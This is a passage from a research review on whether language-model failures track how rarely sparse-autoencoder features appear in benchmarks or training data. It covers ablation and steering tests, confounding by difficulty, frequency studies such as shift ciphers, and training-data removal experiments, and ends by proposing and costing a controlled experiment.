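The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Jin and colleagues measured the raw entries of the final layer, where they found the clearest effect, while Suresh and colleagues counted SAE features in earlier layers. For example, suppose a dictionary contains the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The activation (3, 4) is a multiple of the first direction, although both its entries are nonzero. The activation (5, 0) has only one nonzero entry, but representing it takes both directions. An unfamiliar input could therefore be sparser in its raw entries and still activate more features. Jin and colleagues also warn that their effect is noisy for individual inputs, so it may not help much to predict single failures.

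### Competency Gaps

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, calculate a model's performance separately for each feature. Their method, Competency Gaps, comes closer than the others to testing whether models fail more often on inputs that activate rare features. However, its coverage score measures how well benchmarks, the standard tests for evaluating models, cover each feature, not how well the training data does.

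Let aᵢ(q) be the average strength of feature i over the tokens of question q, and let Aᵢ be the sum of these averages over all the questions in a benchmark. Then

coverage of feature i = Aᵢ / (the mean of A over all features)

A score of 1 means that the benchmark activates the feature as much as it activates the average feature. This differs from FAC, which counts each feature as either covered or missing. If m(q) is the model's score on question q, from 0 to 1, then

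performance on feature i = Σ m(q)aᵢ(q) / Aᵢ

Suppose three of the library's questions activate the loans feature with average strengths of 2, 1 and 1, and the model answers only the first correctly. Its performance on the feature is 2/4, or 50 per cent. Bohacek and colleagues then average both scores over a set of benchmarks.

They applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 4B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained for reasoning. The main set of ten benchmarks covers factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. Of the features in Llama's dictionary, 314 (about 1 per cent) were missing from the whole set, including some about legal compliance and about a model explaining its own limitations. All but one of the benchmarks missed at least 30 per cent of the features, although many of those would be irrelevant to the benchmark's purpose.

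Some of the gaps are easy to check. Features for Cuba and for military conflict almost never appeared together in MMLU, and a search confirmed that MMLU has no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis. SWE-Bench, a test of software engineering, had low coverage of compilation and computer security, and none of its 12 projects is a compiler or a security tool.

Llama did well on features related to programming and offering help, and badly on those related to polite refusals, professional boundaries, time and some mathematical operations. When Bohacek and colleagues randomly dropped a fifth of the questions and repeated the analysis 100 times, the performance scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014. The scores are therefore stable, but this doesn't show that the features explain the errors. They acknowledge that a feature may score badly because it is active on the hardest questions.

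Qwen3 4B had scored badly on a feature for foreign languages and names. To try to confirm this weakness, researchers gave it a logic problem ten times with unnamed characters and ten times with characters called Omar and Mahmoud. It answered correctly eight times without the names and three times with them. The difference is suggestive, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time if the names had no effect. The experiment also needed a version with English names, since any names might have made the problem harder.

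Bohacek and colleagues argue that coverage and performance are connected, because developers may neglect weaknesses that benchmarks rarely test, but they do not report a correlation between the two across features. Features for refusals and boundaries fit this argument, with low coverage and poor performance. Mathematics fits it less well. When the researchers examined Llama with two dictionaries, a feature for derivatives was among the best covered in one, and a feature for differentiation was among the worst performing in the other.

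A correlation would also be hard to interpret. If few questions activate a feature, its performance score may be very high or very low by chance. For three of the models, the researchers' lists of the best and worst features include only those active in at least five benchmarks and on at least 50 questions. This removes much of the noise, but also many of the rare features in question. A feature that is rare in benchmarks may also be common in the training data, as the one for the Cuban Missile Crisis presumably is.

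### Frequency in an open training corpus

No published study appears to have compared how often a feature is active in an open pre-training corpus with how often the model fails on inputs that activate it. Researchers could do this with the Pythia models, for example, which were trained on the Pile, a public text collection, and already have SAEs trained on them. They could count each feature's activations in a large sample of the Pile, calculate the model's performance on each feature with the Competency Gaps formula, and compare the two among questions of similar difficulty.

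Small samples would make it hard to measure how often a model fails when a rare feature is active. If a feature is active on one question in 1,000, a test of 10,000 questions contains only about ten that activate it. If the model's true accuracy on such questions were 60 per cent, its measured accuracy on ten of them would typically be off by about 15 percentage points. Researchers would therefore have to group many rare features together or write new questions that activate them.

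The features also add noise. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examined SAEs that keep a fixed number of features and found that the loss of reliability was concentrated in rare features, while common ones stayed reliable. If a rare feature often fails to activate when it should, researchers will underestimate how common it is and miss some of the questions that involve it, which could hide a real link between rarity and failure.

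*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) offers the closest existing comparison, though it measures failures of a tool rather than of a language model answering questions. The tool generates text meant to activate a chosen feature. At least one of eight attempts worked for 42 per cent of features in the rarest tenth, 74 per cent in the next tenth, and between 91 and 98 per cent in each of the others. Even the features the tool failed on were typically active thousands of times in the text the researchers scanned. If language models followed the same pattern, rarity would matter only below a certain frequency, and an average over the whole dictionary could miss the effect.

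*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that rare features survived pruning, the removal of some of a model's weights to make it smaller, much better than common features did in three families of language models. The paper suggests this is because rare features depend on specialised sets of weights that overlap less with others. This is a reason not to assume that a model represents something poorly just because it seldom comes up, although a feature can survive pruning and still be of little use to the model.

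## Whether rare activation causes failure or marks hard inputs

If researchers found that models fail more often on inputs that activate rare features, there would be several possible explanations. Adding training data for those features would be worthwhile under only some of them.

### Four explanations

In the earlier example, the library's model has seen only one question about loans from other libraries. If it gets half of all loan questions wrong, one or more of these explanations could apply:

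| Explanation | In the library's case | Would more loan examples help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity causes failure | The model has had too little practice with loan questions | Yes |
| Difficulty causes both | Loan questions involve several conditions at once, which makes them both unusual and hard | No more than practice on other hard questions |
| Surface wording causes both | Loan questions quote catalogue codes, which activate rare features and confuse the model | Only if they teach it to read the codes |
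| Failure causes the odd activations | The model misreads the question in an early layer, and later layers then activate features that seldom apply | Only if they correct the misreading |

The typo experiments fit the third explanation, surface wording, which is a particular concern with SAEs. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few typical words into unrelated text activated between 45 and 90 per cent of these features. They also show mathematically that a sparsity penalty tends to preserve a cue that stays the same from text to text, such as the word "wait", and to suppress the more varied activity that accompanies it. A feature that seems to represent a difficult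 skill may therefore respond only to words that often appear alongside that skill.

Researchers can partly check the fourth explanation by measuring features in earlier layers. If the rare features are active before the model's processing goes wrong, the failure cannot have produced them.

### A worked example of confounding

Difficulty alone can produce a large gap in failure rates. Suppose a model fails on 40 per cent of hard inputs and 10 per cent of easy ones, whatever features they activate. Suppose also that 80 per cent of inputs with rare features are hard, compared with 20 per cent of other inputs. For 1,000 inputs of each kind, the results are:

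| | Inputs with rare features | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard inputs | 800 | 200 |
| Failures on hard inputs | 320 | 80 |
| Easy inputs | 200 | 800 |
| Failures on easy inputs | 20 | 80 |
| Overall failure rate | 34% | 16% |

The model fails about twice as often on inputs with rare features, but the rarity does not cause the failures. Training on more examples with those features would help only if it made the model better at hard inputs in general.

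The usual remedy is to match inputs on difficulty, comparing hard inputs with hard ones and easy with easy, and the gap then disappears. But this depends on measuring difficulty accurately. Suppose raters mislabel a fifth of the hard inputs as easy and a fifth of the easy ones as hard. Among inputs they label hard, those with rare features fail 38 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. Among inputs they label easy, the figures are 25 and 12 per cent. About 13 percentage points of the original 18-point gap remain, and a researcher could easily mistake them for an effect of rarity.

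Matching questions on difficulty can also hide a real effect of rarity. If researchers define a hard question as one that other language models get wrong, and those models learned from similar text, the same patterns will be rare for all of them. Some questions may then count as hard only because they involve rare patterns.

Matching questions on human accuracy partly avoids this problem. If people answer two groups of questions equally well but a model does worse on the group with rare features, general difficulty is a less likely explanation. However, people also do worse on unfamiliar subjects, so matching could remove part of the effect of rarity. Some tasks are also easy for people but hard for language models for reasons unrelated to frequency. For example, a model may miscount the letters in a word because it receives the word as one or two tokens.

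### An audit of GPT-2 small

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) examined a case in which one feature seemed to explain most of a model's failures. They gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences in which one person gives something to another. Each sentence stopped just before the recipient's name, as in "After Ann and Tom reached the office, Ann gave the book to". They counted an answer as correct only if the model's first word was the right name. The model succeeded on 239 sentences and failed on 61.

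The researchers then recorded the activity of 24,576 SAE features at layer 8, averaged over the last three tokens. After they corrected for the number of tests, 146 features differed significantly between failures and successes. The strongest, feature 17,491, had an average strength of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. It was active on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. According to its automatic label, it responds to cryptographic keys.

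The sentences used eight objects, including "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with keys, but on only 19 of the other 255. The feature barely activated on the other seven objects. One possible explanation is that GPT-2 confused door keys with cryptographic ones and that this disrupted its answer. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran three checks to test this explanation.

They first removed the feature, a test known as ablation. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, ablation changes the activation x to

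x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

They did this at every token of the 45 sentences with keys. Accuracy fell from three correct answers to two (6.7 to 4.4 per cent), whereas it should have risen if the feature had been causing the failures.

They next checked whether the SAE was needed to predict failure, by training simple classifiers on different inputs:

| Input to the classifier | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
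| Feature 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
| The 100 features most strongly linked to success or failure | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| The 768 raw activations | 0.929 |

The raw activations predicted failure as well as the features did. The comparison may even favour the 100 features, since the researchers appear to have chosen them using all 300 sentences, including those they used to test the classifier.

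Finally, they repeated the analysis on five random samples of sentences. GPT-2 failed on at least 75 per cent of the sentences containing "keys" in every sample, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one. The three features that replaced it were all in the original top five, with nearly the same strength of association. These features probably respond to the same word, so the ranking is less stable than the pattern of failures.

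Most of the features that seemed to indicate failure therefore indicated the presence of one word. Removing the sentences about keys reduced the number of significant features from 146 to 5, although having only 19 failures left also made differences harder to detect.

The audit does not establish why that word caused failures. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the feature may be a by-product of processing "keys", that several features may share the effect, or that the problem may begin in an earlier layer. The scoring could also be responsible, because "gave the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car". Any such continuation counted as a failure, even if GPT-2 had identified the recipient correctly. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested the same model on similar sentences but compared only the scores of the two names, and the right name scored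 higher every time.

The audit is only indirect evidence about the failure claim. It covers one task and one layer of GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, far smaller than those now in use. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi did not measure how often feature 17,491 is active in GPT-2's training data. The feature was uncommon in their sentences but may not be uncommon in the training data, because "keys" is an ordinary English word.

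### Ablation as a test of cause

Ablation can miss a cause when a model has more than one way to reach an answer. Munigety simultaneously removed fifteen features that responded to particular names, and GPT-2 still chose the right name 98 per cent of the time. Removing such a feature did weaken the model's preference for the right name, so the features contributed to the answer but were not necessary for it.

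Ablation may also be an unreliable test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) covers 405 features in Pythia models, each strongly associated with a particular next token. Removing a feature damaged predictions of its own token more than other predictions in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 per cent for control features with similar activity. This suggests that ablation can detect real effects. But removing directions constructed to influence the chosen token often had the wrong effect in two of the four settings. A feature that fails the test may therefore still influence its token's prediction. When the researchers instead activated features where they were normally inactive, 65 per cent had the expected effect.

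Steering, in which researchers strengthen a feature artificially, can mislead in the opposite direction. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on names the model does not know. Pushing it far above its usual strength made the model decline to answer, but setting it to values within its natural range barely changed the model's behaviour. They recommend copying a feature's strength from one natural input to a similar one and measuring how much of the difference in behaviour this removes:

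removal = (behaviour with the feature's own strength − behaviour with the copied strength) / (natural difference in behaviour between the two kinds of input)

For example, suppose a model fails on 60 per cent of questions with a rare feature and on 20 per cent of similar questions without it. If copying the feature's strength from the questions without it lowers the 60 per cent failure rate to 50 per cent, the gap shrinks by 10 of its 40 percentage points, so removal is 25 per cent. Che and Li add a second test for cases where other parts of the model carry the same information. They disrupt an earlier part of the model, restore only the feature, and measure how much of the original behaviour returns.

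Even a perfect ablation would not settle whether rarity causes failure. Ablation tests whether an active feature interferes with an answer, not whether the model was trained on too few examples of the pattern. Removing the braille feature from the library's model, for example, would not add the missing information about where the braille books are. Common features can interfere too, so if removing a rare feature corrected an answer, that would not show that its rarity caused the failure.

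Ablation has also repaired few errors in larger studies. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested two Gemma 3 models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Features predicted wrong answers with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.72. The researchers discarded features that depended heavily on the format of the question, such as the letter of the right option, then removed, reset or strengthened the best remaining features one at a time in the question and options. This corrected 0.189 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 0.058 per cent for randomly chosen active features. The selected features therefore had some influence, but the edits corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 right answers wrong.

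### Baselines without chosen features

A feature can seem to predict failure well only because failure is common. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, found a feature that predicts when Gemma 2 2B will write incorrect code. It flagged 98.5 per cent of incorrect programs, and 70.3 per cent of the programs it flagged were incorrect. The F1 score combines these two figures:

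F1 = 2 × 0.703 × 0.985 / (0.703 + 0.985) ≈ 0.82

Tahimic and Cheng call this reliable error detection, but the model fails on about 70.1 per cent of the problems, so flagging every program as incorrect would also give an F1 score of about 0.82. Removing a different feature, active mostly before incorrect code, fixed 2.2 per cent of errors, while removing an unrelated control feature fixed 5.5 per cent.

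Randomly chosen features are another useful baseline. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE, a method that selects features that should influence the answer. The features it selected predicted errors with an area under the ROC curve of 0.775, but randomly chosen features reached 0.761. Information about errors seems to be spread widely through the activations, so almost any large group of features will capture some of it. A study of rare features would need to show that they predict failure better than equally large random groups and simple measures such as prompt length.

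### Equally hard tasks with different frequencies

Researchers can also control for difficulty by choosing tasks that differ in frequency but require almost the same work. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide puzzle answers and spoilers. A shift of 12 requires the same procedure but is more than 100 times rarer in web text.

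GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, but fewer than 3 per cent with any other shift. The difficulty of counting along the alphabet cannot explain this pattern. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), an earlier version of the study, points out that smaller shifts should, if anything, be easier.

Shifts of 12 and 13 are not perfectly matched. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, shifting in the wrong direction still gives the right answer for 13 but not for 12. This difference can't explain why GPT-4 also did well with shifts of 1 and 3.

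McCoy and colleagues compared common and rare versions of other tasks too:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | Reverse alphabetical order |
| Forming acronyms | First letter of each word | Second letter of each word |
| Calculating | (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit | (7/5)x + 31 |
| Pig Latin, a word game | Add "ay" to each word | Add "uv" to each word |

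The five models generally did better on the common versions, although some scored near zero on both versions of a task. The statistical tests also controlled for the text's length and probability where relevant. Some pairs are less closely matched than the ciphers, since finding a word's second letter may take slightly more work than finding its first. McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks, which would have helped to check whether the paired tasks were equally hard.

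For Pig Latin, they also compared five endings that people might add to words beginning with a vowel. In a large public text collection, the number of examples ranged from 68 for "way" to none for "say". Models generally wrote Pig Latin more accurately with the more common endings, and the differences between endings were significant for four of the five models. A graded effect like this is harder to attribute to a hidden difference in difficulty.

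Other studies of rare tasks do not separate rarity from difficulty. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) makes arithmetic problems rarer by adding digits and counting problems rarer by lengthening the lists, so the rare versions are also harder. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) instead holds frequency fixed. It sorts tokens into ten groups by frequency and swaps them only within a group, so a change in accuracy is less likely to reflect rarer words.

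### Reasoning models

Training models to reason step by step has reduced the effect of frequency. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It scored about equally well on the common and rare versions. Most scores were close to 100 per cent, so the researchers made two tasks harder. The model then sorted lists into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order when every word began with "i". It also decoded improbable sequences of words more accurately with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

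The rare versions sometimes required more computation even when accuracy was nearly the same. On acronyms, o1-preview scored 100 per cent with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters, but it used far more tokens before answering the second-letter version.

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports that a later OpenAI model, o3-mini from early 2025, decoded 98.4 per cent of words in simple ciphers across all 25 shifts at its highest reasoning setting, which leaves even less room for a gap between shifts. However, the test used single seven-letter words that were relatively probable, and o1-preview had also shown little difference between shifts when the answers were probable, so the result does not rule out an effect on harder messages. Researchers would probably need far more difficult tasks to find one in the much stronger models of 2026.

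These experiments are the best evidence here that rarity itself can cause failure, at least in models from 2023 and 2024. But they concern how often whole tasks appear in training data, and nobody has shown that a shift of 12 activates rarer SAE features than a shift of 13. Common tasks may also come with clearer explanations in web text, which could help a model as much as the number of examples does. Researchers have to change the training data to separate the effect of frequency from the effect of clearer explanations.

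## Experiments that remove or add training data

The simplest experiment of this kind is to train two models with the same architecture and training procedure, but include a certain group of examples in only one model's training data. Both models then take the same test, so if only the model trained on those examples answers a question correctly, the question's difficulty can't explain the difference. The experiment still has to control for anything else that changed with the examples, such as the total amount of data, the balance of subjects and the random seed.

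### Documents about a single fact

In an early attempt, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) first counted the pre-training documents relevant to each question in a quiz. A document was relevant to a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25 per cent on questions with about 10 relevant documents to more than 55 per cent on those with about 10,000.

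The count of documents that mention both names is a rough measure. Kandpal and colleagues read one such document for each of 300 questions; 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. But it mattered that the names were counted together. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them no longer correlated with accuracy. A coverage score that counted a Dante feature and a Florence feature separately would have the same weakness.

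To check whether rare questions were simply harder, the researchers looked at human accuracy on a second set of questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. But people had the background text in front of them, so although the comparison shows that rare questions are not harder to read, obscure facts may still be harder to learn.

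Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters, one on a large web corpus and the other on the same corpus without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. They grouped questions by how many relevant documents each had and sampled 100 from each group. The deleted documents made up about 30 per cent of the corpus. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models scored about the same on questions that had few, because the first model already answered those badly.

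This is good evidence that documents about a fact help a model learn it, but the design has a flaw. The second model trained for 30 per cent fewer steps, and the researchers did not train a third model on a corpus with 30 per cent of its documents removed at random. They tried to allow for this by examining only the questions whose documents they had removed, but shorter training could also lower accuracy on those questions, mostly on the ones the first model got right. Shorter training probably explains only part of the drop.

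The small effect on rare questions suggests that removing the last few examples of a rare feature may also change little if the model never learned to handle that feature. Removal experiments work better with features that the model handles well before any examples are removed.

### Invented people

Synthetic facts allow much tighter control. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) points out that nobody can derive one invented fact from another, so a correct answer must come from recall rather than reasoning.

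Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. They trained small models from scratch on short biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. The model, the training settings and the facts stayed the same while the wording of the biographies varied:

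| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|
| One, with fixed wording and order | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same wording but different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and orders | 96.6% |

A larger model trained 1,350 times on a single biography of each person could recite the text almost perfectly but still failed to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the failure to where the model stored the facts. They trained simple classifiers to predict a person's employer from the model's activations at different points in the biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifiers' accuracy was about 2 per cent until just before the employer's name, whereas training on five varied biographies per person brought it close to 100 per cent by the end of the person's own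 name.

The number of examples of a pattern therefore doesn't determine whether a model can use it. The fixed and varied biographies would probably have similar feature coverage, since they contain the same people, cities and employers, but only the model trained on the varied set could answer questions. When the researchers varied the text for only some of the people, accuracy on the rest also rose considerably. Adding examples of one feature may likewise improve behaviour that depends on another.

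In a later part of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual information a model can store. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, while those that saw each fact 100 times stored about 1. Every fact in a training run was equally common, so the difference shows the effect of exposure without competition from more common facts.

Competition can do much more damage. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than models trained without junk. Even with 1,000 exposures to each fact, they were still 1.3 times worse than models given 100 exposures and no junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. How much a model learns from the same examples of a feature can therefore depend heavily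 on what surrounds them in the training data.

### Filtering whole subjects

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed an entire subject from the training data at a larger scale. They wanted open models to lack knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, and they tested for that knowledge with questions about related but less dangerous biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in the main stage and 50 billion in a final stage with more scientific text.

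The simplest filter rejected any document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of documents from the main stage of training. A milder version passed the rejected documents to a classifier, which restored some of them. The filtered datasets repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

| Main stage | Final stage | Biology, options shown together | Biology, options scored separately | General knowledge |
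|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent accuracy. Filtering brought accuracy down to about that level when the model scored each option separately, which makes it harder to guess from clues in the other options. O'Brien and colleagues did not train a model with 8 per cent of its documents removed at random. However, all four filters reduced biology scores by much more than general scores varied between the models, so a random loss of data is unlikely to explain the drop.

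The researchers next tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models that had learned the subject and then been trained to suppress it. Adding examples after pre-training may therefore be a slow way to fill gaps left by pre-training. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still use them, since they answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

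Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pre-training data. They used sparse autoencoder features to label medical tokens in a sample of text, then trained less compute-intensive classifiers on those labels to filter the whole corpus. One version of the method replaced each medical token with a placeholder and left the rest of the document unchanged.

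In one experiment, researchers filtered medical tokens out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was only about 1/30. The largest token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology.

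One reason to filter tokens is that a model can learn a skill from a few examples in unrelated documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short phrases in otherwise English documents. This possibility also complicates any claim that a model will fail because a pattern is rare.

### Experiments that involve internal features

These studies vary the facts, wording or subjects in the training data. Even Rathi and Radford used features to identify medical text as a whole, and did not compare the effects of removing text that activated different features.

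Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, come closer to removing data by activation. They begin with a direction v that represents a trait such as malice, which can come from an SAE feature or from a simple classifier. Their fastest method gives each fine-tuning example the score

score = v · a

where a is the model's activation on that example. Other versions also estimate how training on the example would change the model. Kowal and colleagues applied these methods to fine-tuning sets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the resulting models show less of the trait.

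The result shows that activations can help find the examples that cause a behaviour. The researchers removed examples to get rid of an unwanted trait, so the experiment does not establish that a missing feature causes failure. A person could also have labelled most of the harmful examples by reading them, so it is unclear how much the direction adds beyond ordinary labels.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) reports the best-controlled experiment that removes training data to target an internal part of a model. It studied induction heads, which help a transformer continue a repeated sequence. If A followed by B appears early in a text, an induction head makes B more likely the next time A appears. The researchers estimated how much each training example contributed to these heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models with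 the same settings and data order, but stopped them from learning from the most influential examples, which made up at most 10 per cent of the total.

Removing the influential examples delayed or weakened the heads, while removing the same number of random examples had almost no effect. Repeating the influential examples made the heads form sooner. All the models eventually reached similar scores, so the examples affected how quickly the heads formed more than whether they formed. A single test early in training might have made the delay look like a permanent gap.

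Many of the influential examples were repetitive text such as XML or LaTeX code, although induction heads are also useful in ordinary prose. The data that produces a mechanism can therefore look quite different from the inputs a developer wants it to work on. Chen and colleagues selected examples by estimated influence, not by activation, and their experiments with SAE features were preliminary.

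Changing the amount of data on a subject can also change the features themselves. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models trained with more toxic text represented toxicity with less overlap with other features. Their toxic output was easier to reduce after pre-training, although too much toxic text could reverse this advantage. This fits the theory that rare features have to share more of their space with other features.

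In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) compared the features of image classifiers trained with and without part of their data. They defined features as response patterns that recur across separately trained networks, and did not use an SAE to find them. They trained 20 networks on photographs from 100 classes, and another 20 without 20 of those classes, which made up 20 per cent of the data. Removing the classes eliminated some features and produced new ones.

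They also prove that removing even a tiny share of the data can have this effect. In their example, an easy shortcut predicts the right label for every input. A more complicated pattern is correct for most inputs but wrong for a small group, whose inputs are scaled so that their effect cancels that of the others. A network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut, but one trained without the small group relies on the complicated pattern instead.

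Networks trained on the reduced data had new features but did not perform worse. When Dolgova and colleagues froze the networks and trained a new final layer to recognise flowers, those trained on the reduced data scored 90.29 per cent and those trained on all the data scored 89.71 per cent. Dolgova and colleagues also tested eight methods that try to make a network forget data without retraining it from scratch. The resulting networks scored between 75.46 and 89.69 per cent, and generally did worse the more they lacked the features of the networks trained on the reduced data.

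For one forgetting method, adding the missing features directly to the network's activations recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random features did not. This is good evidence that missing features can cause poor performance on a new task. But the researchers changed the activations rather than the training data, so the result does not establish that new training examples would have had the same effect.

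Comparing the features of separately trained language models is harder. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two such models using a crosscoder, an SAE that learns a single dictionary for both. When one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, the features usually separate clearly into those both models share and those only one has. The two models in this study were trained from scratch and had different designs, and their features separated less clearly. A test of coverage should therefore judge retrained models by their behaviour and not rely on matching their features.

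### A decisive experiment

No study yet seems to have removed training examples by the feature they activate, compared this with random and topic-based removal, and tested predictions made beforehand, although the methods for doing so exist.

The researchers would first train a reference model on all the data, train three SAEs on its activations with different seeds, and then freeze the SAEs. From one SAE, they might choose 20 uncommon features that the reference model handles well, so that its performance has room to drop. They might then find the closest match to each feature in the other two SAEs. They would record which training examples activate each feature in the reference model, and use this record for every later model.

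Before training anything else, researchers would publish, for each feature, a list of questions on which they expect performance to fall and a list of unrelated questions on which they expect it not to. The questions in the first list should activate the feature but share little wording with the training examples, because otherwise the test would mostly measure memorisation.

For each feature f, they would then train these models:

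| Model | Examples removed |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| Feature | Examples that activate f |
| Random | The same number, chosen at random from examples of similar length |
| Topic | The same number, chosen by a topic label without looking at activations |

New text that neither activates f nor has the topic label would replace the removed text, so that all the models train on equal amounts of data. If a burglary feature were active on every text about burglary and on nothing else, the feature and topic models would be identical. The most useful features therefore agree only partly with the best available label.

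Removing documents that activate f also removes examples of the many other features they activate. To reduce this problem, the researchers could keep the documents and exclude only the tokens on which f is active, much as Rathi and Radford did with medical words. They could also remove documents that activate the same other features but not f, and check whether this harms the model as much.

The researchers should also vary the number of examples that activate f, for example by keeping none, 1 per cent, 10 per cent or all of them. The last three datasets would all count as covering f. If coverage alone matters, most of the improvement should come between none and 1 per cent. A steady improvement up to the full amount would mean that frequency matters more. Since the wording of examples had such a large effect on the invented biographies, each reduced set should contain varied examples rather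 than copies of one.

Let F and R be the accuracies of the feature and random models, with p for the predicted questions and u for the unrelated ones. The effect of interest is

effect = (Rₚ − Fₚ) − (Rᵤ − Fᵤ)

Suppose the random model scores 70 per cent on the predicted questions and 72 per cent on the others, while the feature model scores 52 and 71 per cent. The feature model is 18 points lower on the predicted questions and 1 point lower on the others, so the effect is 17 percentage points. The same calculation with the topic model's accuracies gives the effect of removing a topic. The researchers should measure both effects several times during training, in case a gap closes later.

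They should also repeat each run with about five training seeds and use all three dictionaries, since features can change with the SAE's seed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compared removing a feature found by one SAE with removing its closest match from another, in image models. The two removals had nearly the same effect on the model's output for 12 to 70 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and dictionary size.

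| Result | Meaning for coverage |
|---|---|
| Feature removal harms the predicted behaviour more than random or topic removal, with most dictionaries | Strong support for a causal role |
| Feature and topic removal do equal harm | Missing data causes failures, but a topic label finds the data just as well |
| Topic removal does harm and feature removal does not | The features pick out the wrong examples |
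| Feature removal does no more harm than random removal | Evidence against a causal role for these features |
| Feature removal harms unrelated behaviour just as much | The removed examples were useful training data in general |
| The harm disappears with more training | Coverage affects the speed of learning more than its result |

A single failed prediction would not refute the claim, because some features may have little to do with behaviour. But if random removal did as much harm as feature removal for most of the 20 features, at every dose, a general causal role for coverage would be hard to defend. To test the repair claim too, the researchers could continue training the feature models, giving some the missing examples and others an equal number of unrelated ones.

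### What the experiment would cost

For each feature there are five kinds of removal: one for each of the three dictionaries, plus the random and topic removals. With three reduced doses, five seeds and 20 features, this makes 1,500 training runs, plus five on the full data. Training takes roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

arithmetic operations. O'Brien and colleagues measured a factor of 8.32 instead of 6 in their own runs, mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. The estimates below use their figure for the largest model. They also assume 20 training tokens per parameter for the two smaller models, 400 trillion operations per second on each processor, and a price of $3 an hour.

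| Parameters | Training tokens | Processor hours per run | Cost per run | Cost of 1,505 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3.2 billion | 2 | $6 | $10,000 |
| 1.8 billion | 36 billion | 270 | $800 | $1.2 million |
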